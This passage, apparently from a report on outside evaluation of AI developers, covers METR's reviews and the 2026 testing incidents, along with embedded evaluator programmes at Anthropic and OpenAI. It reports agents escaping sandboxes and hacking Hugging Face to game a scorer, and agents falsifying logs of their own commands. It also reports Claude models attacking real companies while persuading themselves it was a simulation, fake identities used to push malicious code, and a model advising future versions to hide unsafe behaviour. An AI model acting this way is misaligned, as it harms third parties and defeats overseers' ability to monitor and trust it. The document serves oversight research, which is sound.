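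Ajeya Cotra of METR went further. In remarks quoted by Zvi, she said Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold, based on her reading of METR's report and the company's policy. Days later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 without treating the threshold as crossed, a decision Zvi criticised in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Cotra's and Anthropic's positions do not flatly contradict each other, because METR's estimate of the acceleration reflected a more capable internal model. But Anthropic still made the decision, and METR could only publish its disagreement.

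The terms of publication also varied:

| Exercise | What METR saw | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 review | Unredacted report, internal critique, checklist answers, one interview | Review for confidential information; no changes |
| March 2026 review | Unredacted report, internal critique, written answers | Right to veto; METR reworded one minor point |
| May 2026 review | Risk report, survey questions, some internal monitoring results | Right to veto; no redactions |
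| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models and non-public information from four companies | Approval of non-public facts, but not of the report |
| October 2026 review | Internal risk report only | Rights to veto and redact; no redactions |
| November 2026 review and investigation | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | Right to redact non-public information; some key findings removed |

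The deepest access led to the most important redactions. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster.

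That is a reasonable argument for withholding the details, but it leaves the public dependent on METR's judgement. METR's staff did not entirely agree with one another, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reasoning without revealing the secrets.

### Reviewing a method instead of repeating an experiment

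Outsiders sometimes cannot reproduce a developer's experimental results. In 2025, METR could not rerun the experiments OpenAI was running for gpt-oss-120b under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules on dangerous capabilities. METR instead reviewed the method and made recommendations. In October, it published a summary of those recommendations and how OpenAI had followed up.

This kind of review takes much less computing power than repeating the work. If it starts early enough, the developer can still correct a poor design. It also leaves a record of which advice the developer took. But a reviewer who sees only the method cannot know whether the developer carried it out properly or reported the results accurately. To check that, the reviewer would need to observe some of the runs or examine a random sample of the raw results.

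### Which parts can grow

The main strength of the company-level design is its breadth. METR asked four companies the same general questions and combined the answers in one public assessment. It could also examine models that the companies had not released.

Later rounds should also be easier, because METR and the companies had to work out the first process without a template and can reuse much of it. METR tentatively planned another round for late 2026. Regular rounds would let evaluators check whether a company had fixed earlier problems, much as METR's second look at the 16-person survey corrected its first.

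The rounds would have to be fairly quick to stay useful. METR published the Frontier Risk Report nine weeks after the assessment period ended. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by more than 40 per cent in nine weeks. The delay was longer for Anthropic's August report, which covered the period up to 15 July. METR published its review of that report's automated-research section on 5 November, and by then Anthropic had finished training two more internal models.

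Each additional company in a review adds statements about training, architecture and monitoring that METR has had limited means of checking, so verification does not grow as fast as coverage. METR could test some of these statements by running the models, as it did when it measured how well they worked without written reasoning. To check others, it would need access to logs, training records and many more company employees, which is roughly what Brundage and colleagues require for an AAL-2 audit. The November investigation moved toward that level of access, but it covered only one subject at one company.

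Labour is therefore a serious constraint. A single team that spent 11 weeks on each of the four companies would need 44 weeks, and by then its first findings would be most of a year old. Four teams could work at once, but each would need people who understand AI research well enough to interpret a company's internal data. The companies also have to assign staff to find documents and answer questions.

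An evaluator could save labour by reviewing every company lightly in each round and investigating one of them in depth, chosen at random. No company would know beforehand whether its answers would be checked thoroughly, so each would have a reason to answer carefully. But the companies would have to agree to deep access in advance, and METR would have to drop the silent exit, because otherwise the chosen company could leave.

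## Accidents during testing, and what outside investigators could establish

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each disclosed that AI models had attacked, or tried to attack, real people or organisations during hacking tests. The testers had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Two of the three test environments belonged to organisations other than the model's developer, so the accidents raise doubts about whether outside evaluators can safely test stronger models. OpenAI let a small outside team investigate its accident.

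### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran its test on its own systems, in an environment its technical report calls secure. In the benchmark, ExploitGym, each agent was told to break into a program using one particular flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software through the same internal service, and some discovered they could leave each other messages there. Agents later used a previously unknown flaw in this service to escape the test environment. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

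METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents with impossible tasks were usually the ones that started looking for ways to cheat, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its programs cannot be broken through the specified flaw. The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers that the scoring software expected, but they believed the software would also check how they had obtained those answers. As METR understood it, OpenAI had never built that check. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked.

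OpenAI's agents had used the same service to communicate in May, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs. Hugging Face announced the intrusion first, without knowing which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed between the first misbehaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its models were responsible.

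### Anthropic, Irregular and an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations in six of these runs. The contractor Irregular had provided the test environment. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

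The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public registry, and the software ran on 15 real systems. The model had considered that the attack might be real, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic took these differences as a tentative sign that newer models behave better, but the comparison is weak because the models faced different scenarios.

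In these incidents, the models did real damage partly because they treated everything around them as a test, which is the reverse of the usual concern about evaluation awareness.

The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic might also have missed them, because it had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts. If six runs in 141,006 are bad, a random 1 per cent sample has about a 6 per cent chance of including any of them. Even a 10 per cent sample would miss all six more often than not.

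According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff were assembling transcripts for METR's inquiry in August, before METR had examined anything, when they found a set that the larger automated search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* (2026) reports that this model had accidentally made its own task impossible and tried eight times to quit before it attacked an outside machine. Irregular had built all four evaluations. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

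### UK AISI's 122 runs

UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they would have the same resources as a capable human attacker. In July it tested seven models on two simulated networks, in 122 runs. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across ten runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real harm.

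Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one of its 35 runs, so Mythos 5 must have misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent. These rates are a poor guide to how often the models would misbehave elsewhere. One agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. Errors in the setup also led some agents to believe they could not solve the task by permitted means, although others misbehaved despite having the instructions they needed.

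UK AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The misbehaviour had begun on 25 July, and the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. It acknowledged that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough.

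### New rules for evaluators

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its search. By 31 August it had restarted both the internal and the external ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company's security work that spring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic has now asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

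- Run the test in a hardened sandbox, normally without internet access, and verify the isolation before each evaluation.
- Before the real test, have the model look for ways out of the sandbox under close human supervision.
- Confirm that each task can be solved.
- State the targets and limits as instructions, such as an order not to use the internet, instead of as claims about the environment.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that goes beyond its scope.

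UK AISI made similar changes. Its staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation, and it is adding live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable.

No single rule would have been enough. ExploitGym's instructions clearly stated which flaw the agents could use, but the agents tried very hard to get around that limit. OpenAI's sandbox had a flaw that nobody knew about. Anthropic said it had relied largely on one layer of defence when it needed several.

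An impossible task lowers scores and can now also lead a capable model to look for a way out of the test. But the rule that tasks must be solvable will be harder to follow as tests become more difficult, because proving that a task is solvable may require someone to solve it first, and evaluators increasingly want tasks that few people can do.

A test without internet access may also understate what a model can do, because a real attacker would have that access. Anthropic allows exceptions, but it will work with the evaluator to decide whether a model that exceeds its scope can be reliably detected and stopped. This is a reasonable precaution with an unreleased model, though it also gives the developer a say in how outsiders test its product.

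### Six days at OpenAI

METR staff members Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra investigated the Hugging Face breach with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 in free computing credits. Their report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

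OpenAI had originally planned a single two-day visit, and the extra time made a large difference. During the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI added a set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was an agent's name, usually referring to one of the main organisers.

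The investigation also changed the explanation of the attack. Early accounts said the agents were trying to steal the test's answers. If METR is right that they were mainly trying to understand the scorer, guarding the answers better would not have removed their reason to attack.

The agreement did not call for the investigators to judge OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. They also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, or the agents' continued intrusion into OpenAI's systems after 13 July. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted. That was a sensible safety measure, but it prevented the investigators from testing how the model would behave in other circumstances.

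The records were not fully reliable. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their own commands. The cases METR found were small and obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had significantly altered the messages.

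### Reading 70,000 messages

A rough calculation shows how little of this evidence three people could have read for themselves. It assumes that each message or file takes one minute and that the investigators worked eight-hour days:

70,000 items × 1 minute ≈ 1,170 hours

3 people × 6 days × 8 hours = 144 hours

At that pace, they would have read about an eighth of the items. This estimate leaves out any extra hours they worked on longer days and any work they did away from OpenAI between visits. It also allows no more time for reading a file than for reading a short message.

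The investigators also did not need to read every message. Reading a random sample of 400 would take less than seven hours and could show what share of the messages concerned the attack, to within about five percentage points. Sampling works less well for reconstructing events. If ten messages out of 70,000 were crucial, a sample of 400 would have only about a 6 per cent chance of including any of them.

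The transcripts were a much bigger problem than the messages. Many ran to several million tokens. Even at one million tokens each, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript. Reading all 1,300 would take about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR acknowledges in its report that one agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, which the investigators did not notice for some time, and that another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents' reports were often hard to follow and failed to highlight the most important findings.

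The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second agent review the case, it suggested that the analysis agent might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since other agents on the message board had approved the change.

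GPT-5.6 Sol had itself made up about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying in its analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. A model from another company could partly check the analysis, but OpenAI would have to let a competitor's model read its unredacted transcripts.

METR believed that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time available. The findings on the sequence of events are fairly well supported because the investigators could trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them. Judgements about what the agents intended deserve more caution because they depend more on summaries that the investigators could not always check.

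### What METR wants from an investigation

On 28 July, the day before its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a general proposal for investigating such incidents. It wanted AI companies to keep systematic records and investigate the most serious incidents in depth, with independent researchers leading these investigations or at least reviewing them thoroughly. According to The Decoder, METR's Frontier Risk Report had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

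Under the proposal, investigators would examine the behaviour itself, including which models and safeguards were involved, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also try to find out whether particular training had reinforced the behaviour and whether the company's planned fixes would deal with its cause. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggested narrower ones to establish the basic facts sooner.

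At OpenAI, METR got only part of the access it had proposed:

| Access METR proposed | Access in the Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to recreate the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small parts missing |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
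| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None, because the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
| For the most thorough inquiries, retraining without parts of the data to find the cause | None, for the same reason |

METR's proposal also covers how investigators should share their findings. At OpenAI, investigators had the right to describe the scope and terms of their work broadly, but the company could remove any other non-public information. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty and removed some background on how the main model was trained and used. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

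METR also worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and acknowledged that this had influenced its drafting and redaction decisions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, and suggested requiring this for sufficiently serious incidents.

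Investigators also need to know that an incident happened. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites. OpenAI had chosen not to disclose this until then, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* (2026).

### The inquiry into Anthropic's incidents

METR's agreement with Anthropic, announced on 9 September, is broader than the one with OpenAI. It initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. Anthropic says METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and that Anthropic employees may share confidential information with METR. METR could therefore look for a wider pattern of behaviour, which the OpenAI agreement excluded.

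The eight weeks would have ended in early November if they began with the announcement. METR's list of updates, last updated on 5 November, contains no report on the incidents. But the list also omits the Hugging Face report, so this is only weak evidence that METR hasn't published one. UK AISI also planned a review by METR, but in August the two were still working out its scope.

An outside view would be useful because Anthropic's explanation has changed. In July the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later it also named two alignment problems. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and they had been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

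Anthropic suspects faulty training tasks that reward cheating contributed to these incidents. During a review that spring, it had flagged more than 10 per cent of its training environments for various problems. To test the idea, it trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much. The experiment shows that such training can produce similar behaviour, but not that it caused the incidents. METR would need to examine the models' actual training to investigate whether it did.

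### Protecting the evaluators

Evaluators also have to keep attackers out of their own systems. METR (2026) describes the two security incidents it had earlier in the year. In March, one of its researchers ran agents on a personal cloud server, and a bug in an AI-written program silently disabled the login. An attacker stole a key to public models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use many tokens and produce many strange errors.

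The attackers in May appeared to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff. At about the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query unpublished evaluation data, including some from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had probed the same connection, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or obtained private data.

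METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal systems and set up alerts for unusual use of its keys. By the end of August, it had also scanned its own evaluations and had no evidence that agents had hacked anyone during them.

Deeper access would make a similar lapse much more serious. The stolen key gave access to models that anyone could pay to use. METR also handles keys to unreleased models and to versions without safeguards, and a thief could use those to get help that the developer withholds from the public. METR puts information about model designs, training methods and internal incidents in its most sensitive category, and a company-wide audit needs this kind of evidence.

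Working on the developer's premises solves only part of the problem. An evaluator that runs its own tests still needs its own secure systems, and the 2026 accidents showed that those systems must also keep the models from getting out. A small organisation may struggle to pay for both kinds of protection. If developers make strong security a condition of deeper access, fewer evaluators will qualify.

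## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems, documents and staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said his company was "unilaterally committing" to the idea. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that he considered such evaluators key to verifying that developers follow the safety practices they describe. Sam Altman of OpenAI responded on 12 September by pledging to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

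Employees of an AI company do not all have access to the same information, so Altman's phrase left a lot to negotiate. By the end of November, Anthropic had given one evaluator broad access, and OpenAI had signed narrower agreements with four.

### What a good arrangement would contain

Charnock and colleagues, most of them from the research institute GovAI, suggest a more exact standard, that evaluators should get the same access as the employees who assess risk inside the company, or as its senior alignment researchers. If evaluators ask for more, the company should provide it or give a specific reason for refusing. The authors divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions and recommend an answer to each.

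| Question | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | At least three things: how the company monitors its AI agents, what it prevents them from doing, and whether its models behave as intended |
| How do they gather evidence? | They test internal systems, talk to staff and read documents |
| How long do they stay? | Continuously, with periodic visits as a stopgap |
| When do they investigate? | All the time, with targeted inquiries after serious incidents or major changes |
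| What terms govern the work? | Terms on access, security, independence and legal protection that both sides accept beforehand |
| What do they publish? | A detailed report at least once a quarter, from which the company can remove only narrowly defined sensitive information |
| Who acts on serious concerns? | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body |

The paper calls for evaluators to combine all three sources of evidence because each can correct the others. Suppose a company reports in a document that its monitor catches nearly all harmful behaviour. An evaluator could attack the live monitor to test that claim, then ask the engineers which parts of the system their own tests had left out. The document alone would not show that the company had used weak attacks or left parts of the system untested.

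They recommend a continuous presence because findings about a company's systems soon go out of date, as Brundage and colleagues also argued. Fixed visits are easier to plan, and companies may agree to them more readily, but a hard deadline discourages evaluators from investigating unexpected results.

Embedding evaluators also has drawbacks. Evaluators on site will come across secrets they did not ask to see, and documents they receive may later become evidence in court. Employees may censor themselves when an evaluator is present, or move sensitive conversations elsewhere. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators' activity, limiting what they can take off site, and making them wait before taking certain other jobs.

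Apollo Research's work at OpenAI is more targeted. Apollo starts from specific claims about the company's models, such as that training did not reward a model for working covertly against its developers. It can then ask for the evidence most likely to disprove those claims.

Much of this evidence comes from training. Apollo Research argues that testing the finished model will not be enough to detect scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while secretly pursuing another goal. It wants outsiders to examine earlier versions of the model, its training tasks and rewards, and how the developer responded to warning signs. A model might scheme visibly halfway through training and later learn to phrase its reasoning innocently, leaving no trace in the final version.

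OpenAI's own findings lend some support to the concern. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* (2026).

METR's October proposal covers broader questions. METR wants to analyse a developer's internal incidents and investigate whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misbehaviour, whether internal agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up the company's progress. It also wants private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

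All three designs extend oversight to training or internal use and leave the conclusions to the evaluator. They differ mainly in who decides what the evaluator examines. With an agreed list of claims, readers know what the evaluator tested, and the company can prepare the right records. But the list can omit the most important problem. The Claude models that attacked real companies while believing they were in a simulation were not secretly working against Anthropic, so an inquiry into covert subversion might have excluded the attacks.

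Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, also raises a deeper objection to starting from claims. She thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to confirm or refute. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she adds that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. A model may do well on a company's alignment tests simply because its training taught it to do well on them. She proposes making the evidence itself open, so that the public does not have to rely on judgements it cannot inspect.

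Her argument is strongest for broad claims, such as that a model is aligned. Evaluators can already check narrower ones, such as whether a monitor covers all of a company's agents. A sensible programme would therefore give evaluators a list of claims to test and some time to look wherever they choose.

### The terms of two short visits

Evaluators had worked inside both companies before the September pledges. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents. METR shared the resulting 26-page report with Anthropic, but only some METR staff could read even a redacted version, so the rest could not check the work (METR, 2026).

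One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research worked inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. They could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied them on site and that their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. OpenAI received the full 61-page report and could remove sensitive information from the broad summary released to the public. The evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, though they expected more openness in future.

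Both visits uncovered previously unknown weaknesses in the companies' monitoring. They worked well as private security reviews because the people who could fix the systems received the details. The public learned much less, and readers of the summary of the OpenAI exercise could not tell whether the company had removed anything from it, let alone anything important.

### METR's place at Anthropic

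On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Reuters reported these terms in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

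Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (2026). This matters because a newly arrived evaluator does not know which questions to ask.

Reuters describes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits to METR, whereas UA.News lists the same categories as material that Anthropic can remove from METR's publications. The difference matters for architecture because METR's confidence in monitoring in its Frontier Risk Report depended partly on what the companies told it about how their models were built. If METR still cannot see the architecture, it has to keep accepting some of those claims without verifying them.

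Excluding customer data protects privacy, but it also prevents METR from checking for itself how models behave in ordinary public use, where situations may arise that never occur inside the company.

METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow subject and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute publicly.
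- Those in the highest tier have employee-like access and similar publication rights.

SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would afterwards consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. A gradual approach makes sense for security, because the company can learn whether an evaluator protects secrets before sharing more of them. It makes less sense for publication, because an evaluator that hopes to move up a tier has a reason to be agreeable while Anthropic can block its report.

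Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, on model evaluations, adversarial testing and assessments of whether models behave as intended. A consulting firm that earns money by helping clients use Claude could have a conflict of interest, because a harsh report on Anthropic could damage its business. METR, which takes no payment, does not face that particular conflict.

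The October terms came out of difficult negotiations. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. The new terms did not apply to work already under way. Jurkovic and colleagues published their review five days after the announcement but worked under the older terms, because METR had taken on the job earlier. They expected different terms in future.

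### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI divided its programme among four organisations under agreements it announced on 16 November. The agreements cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI called the access "deep" and said assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems.

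**Apollo Research** has the most detailed published terms. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims:

1. Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out such subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo can query versions of a model saved during training and see code, datasets, reasoning text and the rewards the model received. Apollo and OpenAI agree beforehand on the models and periods Apollo will examine. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. UA.News reports that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names.

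Apollo can test the claim about red teaming by running its own attacks. It could disprove the claim about internal use with one clear counterexample, but to confirm it, Apollo would need records of all internal use and a reliable way to search them. Records of flagged behaviour would not be enough, because they would omit any attempt that OpenAI's monitors missed.

METR will search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can sample saved versions of the model, the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records. A broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on an agreement about its scope. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, quoted by Zvi, that the work is narrower than METR's proposal. METR had wanted a broad survey of misalignment,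 including internal incidents.

**Transluce** will spend about six weeks checking whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough and cover enough. Such tests can miss serious problems. Charnock and colleagues give the example of Hacker-Opus, a reward-seeking Anthropic model that was very willing to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, although Anthropic's automated alignment tests had detected no severe misalignment. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce and OpenAI also plan an eight-week follow-up in early 2027 on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

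**Goodfire** specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own staff, and will publish some of what they learn. Zvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. This work could make models safer, but it is more technical help than outside oversight.

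### The two programmes compared

| | Anthropic's arrangement with METR | OpenAI's first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Four separate subjects in alignment and safeguards |
| Duration | Amodei promised "ongoing access" | Four months for Apollo, about six weeks for Transluce |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams, apart from the excluded categories | Selected models, training records and internal tests, depending on the subject |
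| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview; Transluce gets contact with relevant researchers |
| Publication | METR needs no approval | Apollo will publish two reports; Transluce cannot report on internal-only models; Goodfire writes mainly for OpenAI |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, which METR may dispute in public | OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
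| Funding | METR accepts no payment | METR accepts no payment; OpenAI supplies Apollo and Transluce with tools and computing power |

OpenAI's programme has a clear advantage in using four organisations with different skills, which are less likely to share blind spots. Its evaluators may also go deeper on particular subjects. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, they will put about 100 person-weeks into four claims. Anthropic's arrangement is better suited to finding problems that nobody thought to put in a contract.

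Although the redaction rules differ, both let the evaluator keep its conclusion and let the company remove at least some of the supporting evidence. This may matter most for findings about training. Suppose Apollo found a set of training tasks that rewarded a model for hiding mistakes. It could publish that conclusion, but the tasks might be confidential, and without them other researchers could not judge how serious the problem was or check their own models for it. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and developers told Reuters that this kind of information, which is both valuable to the company and relevant to risk, had caused disputes and redactions.

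### Criticism of OpenAI's programme

Many safety researchers thought the November agreements fell well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said interviews "help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

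OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. A spokesperson added that assessors can ask to talk to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, said the company was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for checking its safety claims.

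OpenAI's reply does not answer the main complaint, because Altman had already set a standard in his pledge of 12 September. Its point about standards is still fair, and a first trial can reasonably be limited. Zvi noted that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. He welcomed the agreements as a first step but concluded that the access was nothing like an employee's.

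Access to Slack is harder to judge. Evaluators would see what employees tell each other when they are not preparing an answer for an outsider, but Slack also mixes safety discussions with personal information and business plans, as Charnock and colleagues point out. A company could reduce that problem by opening selected channels or by letting evaluators search for particular incidents. Either would give evaluators some access, though less than an employee has.

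The rules on interviews are a more serious weakness. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. A simple example shows what this could cost. Suppose that two engineers in a department of 100 know about a problem, and an evaluator interviews ten people at random. The chance of reaching at least one of the two is

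1 − (90/100 × 89/99) ≈ 19 per cent

More interviews would help, but it would be much easier if the two engineers could come forward. Anthropic's encouragement to share information makes that more likely. OpenAI's rule discourages it, because the engineers would know that their employer would hear about the contact. If the company chooses the ten interviewees, the 19 per cent figure no longer applies.

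Apollo also cannot publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule helps prevent errors, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But asking for confirmation tells OpenAI what an employee said, and with a short list of approved interviewees, the company may be able to guess who said it.

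Recent dismissals at OpenAI heightened these concerns. Zvi reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. He took no position on whether OpenAI was justified. He says all three saw the November programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge and thought its structure made it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

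One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that during his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating with the company over small improvements in access. Altman had already promised employee-like access, so Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He wrote that nobody had a good answer.

The three former employees have first-hand knowledge, but they are in a dispute with the company, and the public cannot see what information they shared. A company has to be able to punish real leaks, but the dismissals, fair or not, could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. Clear written rules on what staff may share, with protection for those who follow them, would reduce that risk.

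### How deep the access goes

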